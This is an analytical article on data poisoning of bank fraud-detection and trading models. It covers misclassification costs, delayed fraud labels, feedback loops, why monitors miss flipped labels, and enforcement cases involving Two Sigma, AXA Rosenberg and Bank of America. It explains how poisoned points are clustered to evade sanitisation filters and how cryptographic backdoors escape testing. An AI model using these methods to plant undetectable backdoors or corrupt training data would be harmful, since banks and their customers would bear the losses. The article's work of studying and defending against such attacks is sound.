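Customers locked out of their money may suffer losses that don't appear in the bank's accounts. A declined rent payment could lead to a late fee, and someone with only one bank account might be unable to buy food. In Britain, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that stronger scam controls had made some legitimate payments harder, mainly those that banks considered high-risk. It found little evidence of wider harm, but it had limited evidence to draw on. The bank's formula includes harm to customers only if they complain, claim compensation or leave.

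### What one missed fraud costs

The $95 is plausible for card payments. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the average loss per case in 2025 was £158 for card fraud overall and £132 for remote purchases. UK Finance counts each defrauded card as one case, however many payments the thief made with it, so the average loss per payment is probably lower.

Scams in which customers send the money themselves cost much more, averaging about £2,300 per case in the UK in 2025. If a false positive costs £5 and the bank bears the whole loss, its fraud-probability threshold for such transfers should be about 0.2%.

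A single average can also mislead. Wedge and colleagues built a new model that reduced false positives by 81%, from 289,124 to 53,592, while missing only about 500 more frauds. Yet the total cost rose from €444,560 to €678,283, because the average loss per missed fraud was €122, compared with €26 under the old system.

They then multiplied each score by the payment amount before choosing a threshold. False positives rose again, to 133,254, but the total cost fell to €255,066. All of the test cards had been used for fraud at least once, so these savings may not carry over to a bank's ordinary traffic.

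Recall alone is therefore a poor measure of the damage from poisoning. In one case from the simulated attack on the Italian bank, stolen transfers averaged around €3,100, more than thirty times the $95 assumed here.

Banks and shops can therefore set a separate threshold for each payment, and *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) derives one for bank transfers. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that takes the value of the order into account. Their rule, slightly rearranged, is to investigate an order when its fraud probability is at least

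$$\frac{vm+f+c}{v(m+d)+f}.$$

Here $v$ is the order's price, $m$ the profit margin, $d$ the share of the price lost to a fraud, $f$ the cost of annoying an honest customer and $c$ the cost of the investigation. If $c$ is zero, this reduces to the earlier threshold, where a false positive costs $vm+f$ and a missed fraud costs $vd$.

Suppose $m$ is 10%, $d$ is 90%, $f$ is $5 and $c$ is $1. The threshold is 32% for a $20 order, 15% for a $100 order and about 10.5% for a $1,000 order. Under this rule, it takes fewer wrong fraud labels to trigger investigations of a group of expensive orders than of a group of cheap ones. The formula treats every honest order under investigation as a lost sale, which overstates the cost if some of those orders still go through.

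Fraud can also drive customers away, even if they get their money back. Vamsi Kanuri studied 422,953 customers of a large US bank over five years, according to the Mendoza College of Business. Victims tended to lose trust and leave if the bank couldn't tell them who was responsible. When the bank identified the culprit, victims' trust grew, Kanuri told Banking Dive.

### Industry totals for false declines

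Companies that sell fraud controls often claim that false declines cost much more than fraud. According to ClearSale's *False Declines Lead to More Losses than Fraud*, the popular figure of $443 billion a year began as a projection for 2021 by the research firm Aite Group, based on a study of 100 executives at US online retailers. ClearSale, which sells fraud screening, sponsored the report. The US bank PNC has since presented the projection as revenue that the world loses "each year".

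Another common figure is $118 billion, the total value of wrongly declined payments in the United States, including any that customers later completed in another way. It comes from *Overcoming False Positives* (Marchini and Van Dyke, 2015), a Javelin paper based partly on a survey of 3,200 consumers. Riskified, another seller of fraud screening, sponsored the paper.

Wedge and colleagues, among others, compare this figure with about $9 billion in actual card fraud. But a declined sale costs less than its full price. If half of the customers succeed on a second try, merchants lose $59 billion in sales. At a 10% profit margin, they lose $5.9 billion in profit, and card issuers lose about $1 billion in fees at 1.75%. By this rough calculation, false declines cost less than fraud in the short term, but they could cost more once customers who leave for good are counted.

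Estimates that try to count only lost sales also disagree widely. PYMNTS's *43% of Retailers Say False Declines Are a Major Problem for Shoppers* estimates that false declines put nearly $160 billion of US sales at risk in 2023, with more than $80 billion lost for good. PYMNTS worked with the payment company Nuvei and surveyed 300 e-commerce executives. Payments Next's *False declines cost merchants $20.3 billion* gives only $5.32 billion for US shoppers who didn't buy an item after a false decline. The estimates may cover different years and kinds of purchase, but the fifteenfold gap between $80 billion and $5.32 billion is too large for either figure to be a useful guide.

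In a report for Visa, the research firm Datos Insights puts false declines at 1.51% of e-commerce sales and equates this with nearly $265 billion in lost revenue by 2027, without addressing whether customers completed the purchase on a second try. A bank can check its own records to see whether a customer soon made the same purchase with the same card. It can't see a purchase made with another bank's card, but the merchant often can. Banks and merchants could estimate lost sales much better than any of these totals do by combining their records.

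### Official fraud totals

Totals for fraud losses are firmer because payment firms report them to regulators or trade bodies. In the European Economic Area, payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the ECB (2025). Credit transfers accounted for €2.2 billion and cards issued in the area for €1.33 billion, the EBA reports. In Ireland, payment fraud rose 27% to €179 million in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland (2026), which estimates that fraud affects about one payment in 10,000.

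UK Finance counted £1.28 billion in fraud losses in 2025. Of this, £703.4 million was unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards. The other £576.4 million was authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending money themselves. Banks stopped a further £1.68 billion in attempted unauthorised fraud. The loss figures include money that banks later recovered.

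The trend in fraud losses depends partly on how each loss is assigned to a year. UK Finance reported that losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Frontier Economics found that scams sent through the UK's Faster Payments system were worth about 21% less per month after October 2024 than in 2023. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the scam took place. Victims of investment scams may take years to notice, so a rise in UK Finance's total can partly reflect old fraud.

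### Who bears the loss

The costs in the formula depend on who pays. UK banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised card fraud, though they may recover some of the money from merchants through chargebacks. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in Europe in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payments.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent. The rules exclude card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency transactions (Which?, *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*).

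Victims got back £316 million over the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses that firms accepted as reimbursable, according to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). Frontier Economics, which also counts claims outside the rules, found that reimbursement rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The rate ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms record claims differently.

These shares affect the best threshold. Suppose a scam costs £2,000 and a false positive costs the sending bank £5:

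| What the sending bank pays | Its loss | Its best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | £2,000 | 0.25% |
| Half, with full reimbursement under the UK rules | £1,000 | 0.50% |
| 15%, with the customer paying the rest | £300 | 1.6% |

When customers bear most of the loss from fraud, a bank that considers only its own costs will approve riskier transfers. It also has less reason to look for scams mislabelled as legitimate payments, since missing them costs it little. The UK rules give the sending bank more reason to look for these scams and give the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money.

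Better controls also cost money. Frontier Economics estimates that the UK policies cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, excluding refunds, while losses from the scams they cover fell by about £73 million a year. It couldn't separate the effect of the policies from other changes, so they may not have caused the whole drop. The PSR planned a formal consultation in December 2026 on its next steps, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

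## Why contamination can go unnoticed

The blocked ticket sellers cost the example bank about $99,400 per period, but the bank could calculate this only if it knew the declined payments were legitimate. In practice, it has scores, blocks, and whatever fraud labels have arrived so far, all of which can look normal while the model does damage.

### Fraud labels arrive late

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues give the example of a company waiting about a month before it counts an undisputed payment as genuine.

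A month is often too short. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, report how long fraud labels took to arrive for payments that the payment company Ant International handled in April and May 2026:

| Days after the payment | Share of fraud labels received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

These shares count only the labels that had arrived by late October, so the true shares are probably slightly lower.

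Suppose the example bank has the same delays. Its model normally misses 2,000 frauds per period, and after 30 days about 690 of them would still be labeled legitimate. The bank would know of only 9,310 frauds, of which it caught 8,000, so its recall would appear to be 86% when it is actually 80%.

Delays in learning about missed frauds can hide a damaged model. If poisoning lowers recall from 80% to 70%, the bank catches 7,000 of 10,000 frauds and misses 3,000. After 30 days it knows about 1,965 of the missed ones, so measured recall is 78%. Comparing this with the 80% from an older period, for which all the labels have arrived, shows a fall of two points instead of ten. Comparing both periods after 30 days would show a fall from 86% to 78%.

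*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls the wait for labels a "blind period" and notes that payment firms often allow 120 days or more when they evaluate fraud models. Regulated firms also need time to validate and install a new model, so confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

Checking a random sample of payments by hand helps less when the results arrive late. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a rule that allows automated decisions only when there is enough recent audit evidence to issue a certificate. With 10% of payments audited in one card-fraud dataset, a certificate was available 25.4% of the time when labels arrived immediately, but only 2.9% of the time when they arrived seven periods late.

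Trading firms usually wait far less for their labels.

### A blocked payment can confirm its own label

If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, the customer may eventually report it, but if it blocks a legitimate one, the sale never happens and there may never be evidence that the payment was legitimate. This is an example of the selective labels problem, which *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes as having to evaluate a decision system with data produced by the existing system's decisions.

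*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) argues that a blocked payment is only suspected fraud, so firms shouldn't treat it as a labelled example. But firms commonly reuse blocked payments as examples of fraud, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022). If the example bank did this, it would label all 57,950 blocked payments as fraud, plus the 2,000 frauds that customers report. About 83% of its fraud labels would then be false.

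After the first retraining, the bank would block all 20,000 payments in the poisoned segment. If it recorded them as fraud, the original 1,000 wrong labels would lead to 19,980 new ones without any further action by the attacker. The segment's observed fraud rate would rise from 5.1% to 100%, and the bank's records would show every blocked payment as a fraud.

Leaving blocked payments out of the training data stops the wrong labels from multiplying, but it doesn't correct the original ones. The bank gets no new data from the segment, so the old labels can keep influencing the model until the bank stops training on data from that period.

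Pombal and colleagues tested this loop on more than 500,000 applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They trained a model, gave every application it flagged a fraud label, and used those labels to train the next model and set its threshold. At each of four points in time, they evaluated the models with a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 5% according to the available labels. By the last point, the actual false positive rate had roughly tripled. For older applicants, it rose from 8% to 30%. For younger applicants, the paper gives 15% at both the first and last points, which doesn't fit the tripling and may be a misprint.

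Compounding can explain much of the rise. The first model flags 5% of honest applicants, and the bank records them as fraudsters. The next model can flag the same kinds of applicants without adding to its measured false positives, and can then flag 5% of the remaining honest applicants before it reaches its limit. If each model learned the previous model's decisions perfectly, the true false positive rate would rise from 5% to 9.8%, then 14.3%, then 18.5%, while the measured rate stayed at 5%.

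Nobody attacked the data in this experiment. The feedback loop is weaker where an investigator calls the customer about each alert, because the customer's answer can correct the label. Some firms also approve a small share of payments regardless of their score, which gives them true labels but lets some fraud through.

### The test data contains the same errors

A bank usually tests a new model on rows that it kept out of the training set. If those rows come from the same records, they contain the same kinds of wrong labels. In the poisoned segment, 1,020 of the 20,000 payments are labelled as fraud, though only 20 really are. With a cost of $5 per false positive and $95 per missed fraud, the bank would compare these amounts:

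| | Using the recorded labels | Using the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of blocking the whole segment | $94,900 | $99,900 |
| Cost of approving the whole segment | $96,900 | $1,900 |

Blocking the segment saves $2,000 according to the recorded labels, but it actually wastes $98,000. A test with those labels would therefore favour the poisoned model over an accurate one.

Frauds that nobody reports distort the test because it counts them as legitimate. A model that approves them is not penalized, and a better model that flags them appears to produce false positives.

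Test data from a later period can avoid the original errors, provided the attack or the faulty process has stopped. But if the poisoned model is already in use, it affects which payments from that period get a true label.

### Poisoned rows can look ordinary

Many tools for cleaning training data look for unusual rows, so they can miss a flipped label on an ordinary purchase, because the flip leaves the purchase's features unchanged. In the attack on the Italian bank, the thefts imitated each victim's habits. Paladini and colleagues add that such an attack harms the model only for the victims and may work so slowly that a clear drop in performance takes a long time to appear.

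People can miss poisoned rows too. In *SAGE* (2026), 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned examples with altered features but unchanged labels. A hand-checked dataset may therefore still be contaminated. A fraud investigator who can call the cardholder has better evidence than an annotator who sees only the example, but can't call about every row.

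Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks designed to evade data-cleaning filters. Of the five filters they used, two removed points too far from the centre of their class, one removed points that a preliminary model fitted badly, one removed points that didn't follow the main patterns in the data, and one removed points without close neighbours.

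An attack designed to get past filters for poisoned data raised the error rate of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, by adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data. Attacks that did not account for the filters had failed.

Koh and colleagues used two main ideas:

1. Put the poisoned points close together. Each one then has close neighbours. The preliminary model also has more reason to fit a whole cluster than a single odd point, so the points no longer stand out as badly fitted.
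2. Find the most harmful points that stay within the filters' limits. This works against the filters based on class centres, which a small share of poisoned data can barely move.

They also prove that, for two common kinds of linear model and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, the attacker needs only two distinct points, one in each class. Copies of those two points can achieve any result that many different poisoned points can. The attacker can make small random changes to the copies so that they aren't exact duplicates.

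The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data and how the defender would train the model, which is far more than a bank's customer would know. At the example bank, adding 3% to the training data would mean 300,000 extra payments, thirty times the number of frauds. Although the individual points passed the filters, a jump in the error rate from 3% to 24% would be hard to miss. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would have to aim for less damage or a smaller target.

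Later work found that the danger depends heavily on the data. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens resisted the known attacks at 3% contamination without filters and at 10% with them. The filters also made the spam dataset more robust. But in malware detection, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) found that poisoned files similar to normal ones mostly got past the defences.

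### Customers, fraudsters and markets change anyway

Even when a bank notices that its model has changed, there is usually an innocent explanation. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that customers spend more, and differently, during holidays. The number of frauds per day also varied considerably in their data on European online card payments. In addition, a bank expects a newly retrained model to behave differently from the old one.

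Genuine drift can cause the same symptoms as poisoning. In another experiment, Pombal and colleagues added two artificial features to the account-opening data. These made fraud easier to spot in one group of applicants during training, but became useless afterwards, as if the fraudsters had adapted. The best models then caught less fraud, although nobody had corrupted their training data. A bank that saw only the drop in recall couldn't tell whether drift or poisoning had caused it.

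Trading results are even harder to interpret because the patterns are so weak. Suppose a model predicts the direction of a price correctly 52% of the time. After $n$ independent trades, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error falls to one percentage point, half the model's two-point advantage over guessing, after 2,500 trades. A firm that makes one such trade a day would need about ten years to make that many, and the market would probably have changed by then. Accuracy is also a poor guide to profit, as the poisoned model for Google shares showed.

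Firms can monitor inputs and scores without waiting for labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested such monitoring on 590,540 online payments by training a simple model on the first 30 days and altering the later data in several ways. A combination of three monitors detected changes to the inputs in every test period but missed changes that affected only the link between the inputs and fraud.

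Label flips leave the inputs unchanged, so monitoring the inputs won't detect them. The scores do change once the bank retrains the model, but whether anyone notices depends on how the bank measures that change.

### Small changes in a large total

A standard measure for this is the population stability index. The bank divides the scores into bands and compares the share of payments in each band before and after. If $q_j$ is the old share in band $j$ and $P_j$ the new one, the index is

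$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

The population stability index is zero if nothing has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary interpretation, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. These thresholds are rules of thumb. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the index so that firms can use a statistical test instead.

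The example bank normally blocks about 58,000 of its 10 million payments, or 0.58%. Suppose it now blocks 20,000 more, or 0.78% in total, because of the poisoned segment. With one band for blocked payments and one for approved payments, the index is

$$(0.0078-0.0058)\ln\frac{0.0078}{0.0058} + (0.9922-0.9942)\ln\frac{0.9922}{0.9942} \approx 0.0006.$$

This is less than a hundredth of the customary alarm level. The next table compares it with two other measures, and with a case in which the damage is ten times smaller:

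| | 20,000 more blocks | 2,000 more blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.0006 | 0.000007 |
| Fall in accuracy, using true labels | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| Rise in the number of blocks | 34% | 3.4% |

In the larger case, someone checking only the index or accuracy would probably miss a change that is visible in the number of blocks. The index wouldn't reach 0.1 until the bank had blocked about 510,000 payments, nearly nine times the usual number.

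The index is so low because it multiplies the relative change in each band by the change in that band's share of all payments. Blocked payments are a tiny share of the total, so even a large relative increase in them adds little to the index. Using ten bands of equal size would lower the index further, because the blocked payments would be only a small part of the top band. Moving 20,000 payments into that band would then give an index of at most about 0.00008.

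du Pisanie and colleagues discuss an alternative that takes the largest relative change in any band. With the same two bands, this gives 34%, the same as the rise in blocks. But they warn that it can overreact to small changes when there are many small bands.

In the smaller case, even the number of blocks isn't much help, because a holiday or a new merchant could easily cause a 3% rise. The 2,000 extra blocks would be statistically significant, since chance alone would usually change the number by only a few hundred from one period to the next, but that wouldn't show that poisoning caused them.

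Statistical tests don't solve this, because with so much data they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%. A bank that investigated every such result would rarely find anything wrong, and its staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

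The damage is obvious within the segment, where the number of blocks rises from about 116 to 20,000, but the bank has to look there to see it. If it divided all its payments into segments of this size, it would have 500 counts to check, and the damaged group might be spread over several segments.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how two shifts in a bank's customers can leave the average risk of default unchanged, so an analyst who sees only the average wrongly concludes that the customers haven't changed. Similarly, if poisoning makes a fraud model block 2,000 more payments in one segment and 2,000 fewer in another, the total number of blocks stays the same.

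Complaints from customers and merchants may be the first sign of a blocked segment. They don't depend on fraud labels, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that such signals can take days or weeks to appear and can also result from policy changes or the time of year.

### Backdoors that tests can't find

A backdoor can leave all these measures unchanged until someone uses it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

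"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds that it is accurate. But Snoogle has added a backdoor and secretly sells loan applicants a service that tells them how to make tiny changes to their application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

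The first version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Snoogle makes the model check each application for a valid signature hidden in its small details. If there is one, the model gives the answer Snoogle wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that no one can do this in a reasonable amount of time. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications can't create a new one. The method works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from someone who tests the model's answers. An expert who can read the model's code might find the signature check.

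The second version hides the backdoor even from someone who can see the whole model and its training data. Snoogle follows the agreed training method, except that it secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Telling these apart from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for particular kinds of model, including a simple type of neural network with one hidden layer.

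Both proofs concern a malicious trainer, so they don't apply to a customer, merchant or fraudster who can only add rows to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier research had found statistical traces of them. The proofs are more relevant to a bank that buys a finished model from a vendor than to one that trains its own.

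Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a model can learn to recognise a backdoor trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many such examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a trigger that is too hard for this defender to learn. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this result.

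The defender therefore has no fundamental disadvantage, but still needs examples of inputs with and without the trigger. A bank that doesn't suspect a backdoor is unlikely to have any labelled examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't provide a way to find the first one.

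## What recorded cases show

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned a live bank fraud model or trading model. A general web search turned up no such case, and none appears in case studies 42 to 54 of *ATLAS* (2020), the US non-profit MITRE's regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Those are only 13 of the catalogue's 68 case studies, so this conclusion is provisional.

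Whether poisoning has been recorded also depends on the definition. Biarese counts every fraud that gets past a regularly retrained model as poisoning, and by that standard it must happen at large banks all the time. But there seems to be no recorded case in which someone deliberately corrupted a financial firm's training data and investigators traced a change in the model to that data.

### Poisoning outside finance

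Attackers have poisoned live systems in other fields. ATLAS lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations. Users repeatedly fed it racist language, partly through a "repeat after me" function, and it began to use such language unprompted. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, also lists a 2020 incident at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

A spam filter resembles a fraud model because criminals write much of its input and can profit from its mistakes. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between November 2017 and early 2018. Criminals were therefore already willing to try poisoning a large commercial classifier, though these attempts don't prove that they caused lasting damage.

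One ATLAS case involves financial fraud, but it is evasion rather than poisoning, as nothing suggests that the attacker changed the model. A man applied for unemployment benefits in California using stolen identities and forged driver's licences that showed him in various wigs. The identity-checking company ID.me matched his selfies to the licence photos, and some of the claims went ahead.

### Why an empty record is weak evidence

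A poisoning case becomes public only if a bank notices the damage, works out that poisoning caused it, and discloses it. Late labels and contaminated test data make the damage hard to notice, and a bank that does notice it can mistake it for ordinary drift. Even a bank that identifies poisoning has reason to stay quiet, since an announcement could alarm customers and show other criminals what works.

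Suppose that banks notice one attack in five, correctly identify one in five of those, and disclose one in ten of the attacks they identify. Each attack then has a 0.4% chance of becoming public. If the attacks are independent, the chance that none of $n$ attacks becomes public is

$$(1-0.004)^n.$$

| Attacks that took place | Chance of no public case |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

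The three rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With rates like these, a lack of recorded cases would be good evidence against thousands of successful attacks but very weak evidence against a few dozen.

Vectra AI looked for any figure on how often data poisoning happens and found none in several major sources, including the SANS 2026 AI Survey, Stanford's 2026 AI Index and published research from Gartner, Forrester and IDC. The World Economic Forum and Accenture's 64-page cybersecurity outlook for 2026 doesn't contain the word "poison". Vectra AI sells security products and would benefit from an alarming figure, which makes its report that it found none more believable.

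Three enforcement cases show how long a faulty model can stay in use and how much its mistakes cost, though none of them involves poisoned training data.

### Two Sigma's altered trading models

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that trades on the forecasts of many computer models. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that an employee, Jian Wu, secretly manipulated at least fourteen of these models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC, Wu told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, but he had changed them so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

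In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the quant, Wu, got past his firm's checks by waiting until it had approved and released a model, then altering the model's parameters. The office also alleges that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release.

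A copied forecast can do harm even if it is just as accurate as the original. Suppose a firm averages four forecasts whose errors are independent and equally large. If $w_i$ is the weight on forecast $i$, the typical error of the average, as a multiple of one forecast's error, is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When a firm averages four independent, equally accurate forecasts, the typical error of the average is 0.5 times that of a single forecast. If one forecast is secretly a copy of another, the copied forecast has a weight of one half instead of a quarter, and the typical error rises by 22%, to 0.61. The firm is also betting twice as much as it intended on one idea. Similarly, the SEC alleges that the changes made Two Sigma trade in different amounts and concentrations from those its strategies called for.

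Testing each model separately might not have revealed the problem, because a copy of a good model passes the same tests as the original. Stempel reported for Reuters that, according to the authorities, the scheme began to unravel in 2023 when employees noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than expected. The employees could see this by comparing the models' forecasts, without knowing which ones were right.

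The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at $165 million at least, which Two Sigma repaid. This figure isn't the net effect on all clients, because altered trades can also make money by luck. The SEC had already fined Two Sigma itself $90 million in January 2025 for failing to fix known weaknesses around its models.

Wu's alleged motive was pay. Stempel reports that Wu received $23.5 million in 2022. Two Sigma later cancelled $8 million in performance grants but hadn't recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses when the SEC filed its case in September 2025.

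Prosecutors charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The charges are allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that Wu, in his own filing, blamed the firm's inadequate controls on a feud between its two founders. Weak controls would explain how the changes were possible without making them authorised.

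If the allegations are true, Wu's conduct is close to what NIST calls model poisoning, because he changed the parameters of live models directly. It isn't data poisoning, since nobody accuses him of corrupting the training data. The allegations about misleading datasets concern the tests. But an employee who can change live parameters and produce misleading test data could probably edit training labels too, and a firm that approves models without checking what is actually running would be just as likely to miss it.

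### AXA Rosenberg's hidden coding error

An error entered the code of AXA Rosenberg's investment model in April 2007, according to InvestmentNews' *Axa pays $240M to settle claim it hid flaw in quant model*. The Californian investment manager did not tell its clients until about three years later. The SEC (2011) found that the error had disabled one of the model's key components for managing risk.

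Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and the model's creator, learned of the error in June 2009. He told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately. When the board discussed the model's performance that October, he denied that the model had significant errors. The firm disclosed the error to SEC examiners in late March 2010, after learning that they were about to inspect the firm, and told its clients in April.

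Clients had already complained about the poor results. The firm blamed other causes and assured them that the model was controlling risk correctly. Outsiders cannot easily disprove such an explanation, since a sound investment model can also perform poorly for a year.

The SEC put the losses at about $217 million across more than 600 client portfolios, or at most about $360,000 per portfolio on average. It says Rosenberg's delay caused additional losses, but its summary gives no separate figure for them, so it's unclear how much came from the error itself and how much from hiding it.

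AXA Rosenberg and its affiliates agreed to repay $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. Barr Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, without admitting or denying the findings.

The error was deliberately concealed, but no attacker or corrupt data caused it. It still had the effect a careful attacker would want, because it weakened the model without stopping it from producing plausible trades, and nobody in charge seems to have known about it for more than two years. A poisoned model could be even harder to diagnose, because reading the code can reveal a disabled component but not a wrong label.

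### Bank of America's fraud filter

The best-documented harm from false positives comes from a filter that Bank of America used during the pandemic. The bank issued prepaid cards on which twelve US states paid unemployment benefits. When cardholders reported a theft from a card, the bank had to investigate.

Until late September 2020, an investigation could include checking where the withdrawal was made, looking at cash machine footage and contacting the cardholder. Then, after a surge in claims, the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators. According to the *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the bank automatically denied any claim that met at least one indicator and generally froze the account as well.

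One indicator applied to transactions made with a PIN, so any Californian who reported an unauthorised cash machine withdrawal got an automatic denial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025). But a correct PIN doesn't prove that the cardholder was there, because a thief can copy a card's magnetic stripe and record the PIN. The cards at issue originally had a magnetic stripe but no chip.

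The CFPB found that the bank had wrongly denied about 188,000 claims this way by June 2021. The bank had also re-examined claims it had already investigated and paid, and reversed more than 11,000 permanent credits in California.

A frozen account couldn't receive new benefits either. Some people went weeks or months without the money, and the CFPB lists evictions, foreclosures and car repossessions among the consequences. To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to verify their identity with the state's employment agency, which in August 2020 answered and resolved 1% of its calls. Until March 2021, the only way to avoid this step was to get a hardship complaint to the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

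The bank had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation from September 2020, it acknowledged that it would have to review each account in detail to decide which were fraudulent, and that there were too many accounts for this to be manageable.

According to a bank declaration cited by the court, California's State Auditor had estimated nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims by January 2021. The CFPB's figure of 188,000 covers only the wrong denials. Without knowing how many fraudulent claims the filter stopped, nobody can calculate its precision or how much fraud it prevented.

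The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. Divided by the 188,000 wrong denials, the two penalties come to

$$\frac{\$225\text{ million}}{188{,}000} \approx \$1{,}200$$

each, about 240 times the $5 that the example bank assumes for a false positive. This is only a rough price. The penalties also covered other failures, such as poor telephone service and missed deadlines, while the figure leaves out compensation. The CFPB ordered the bank to refund the disputed money, pay a lump sum for the harm caused by the freeze, and let customers claim more if they could show larger losses.

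A frozen account also does far more harm than a declined purchase, so the $1,200 figure should be used for decisions about freezing accounts and the $5 figure kept for card payments. If wrongly freezing an account costs $1,200 and missing a false claim costs $1,000, then under the earlier cost rule, a bank should freeze an account only when the chance of fraud is above about 55%. A bank that uses the same low threshold for freezes as for declined purchases will freeze far too many accounts.

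The bank settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying its findings. The OCC ended its own order in June 2026, as Hill (2026) reports in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*. The bank still faces a lawsuit on behalf of more than 100,000 Californians. Also in June, it asked the court to break up the classes of claimants because of new evidence of benefits fraud, according to Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*. On 18 August 2026, the court largely rejected the bank's attempt to end the case without a trial, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026) by Altshuler Berzon, one of the law firms suing the bank.

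Bank of America chose these indicators itself, so this wasn't poisoning, and nobody has shown that the filter learned from data. But as with the poisoned segment of ticket sellers, a system treated a whole category of people as suspicious because of one shared feature, and the honest ones had little chance to prove they were honest.

The filter could also have contaminated other models. Each wrong denial recorded a reported theft as a transaction with no error. If the bank had trained a fraud model on those outcomes, up to 188,000 mislabeled claims would have trained it to classify theft as legitimate spending. The 11,000 reversed credits would have been especially damaging, because they replaced the results of investigations with the output of a crude rule. The public findings don't indicate whether any model used these records.

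### Figures that circulate without support

With no confirmed case to cite, people who write about poisoning in finance sometimes rely on numbers that nobody can trace.

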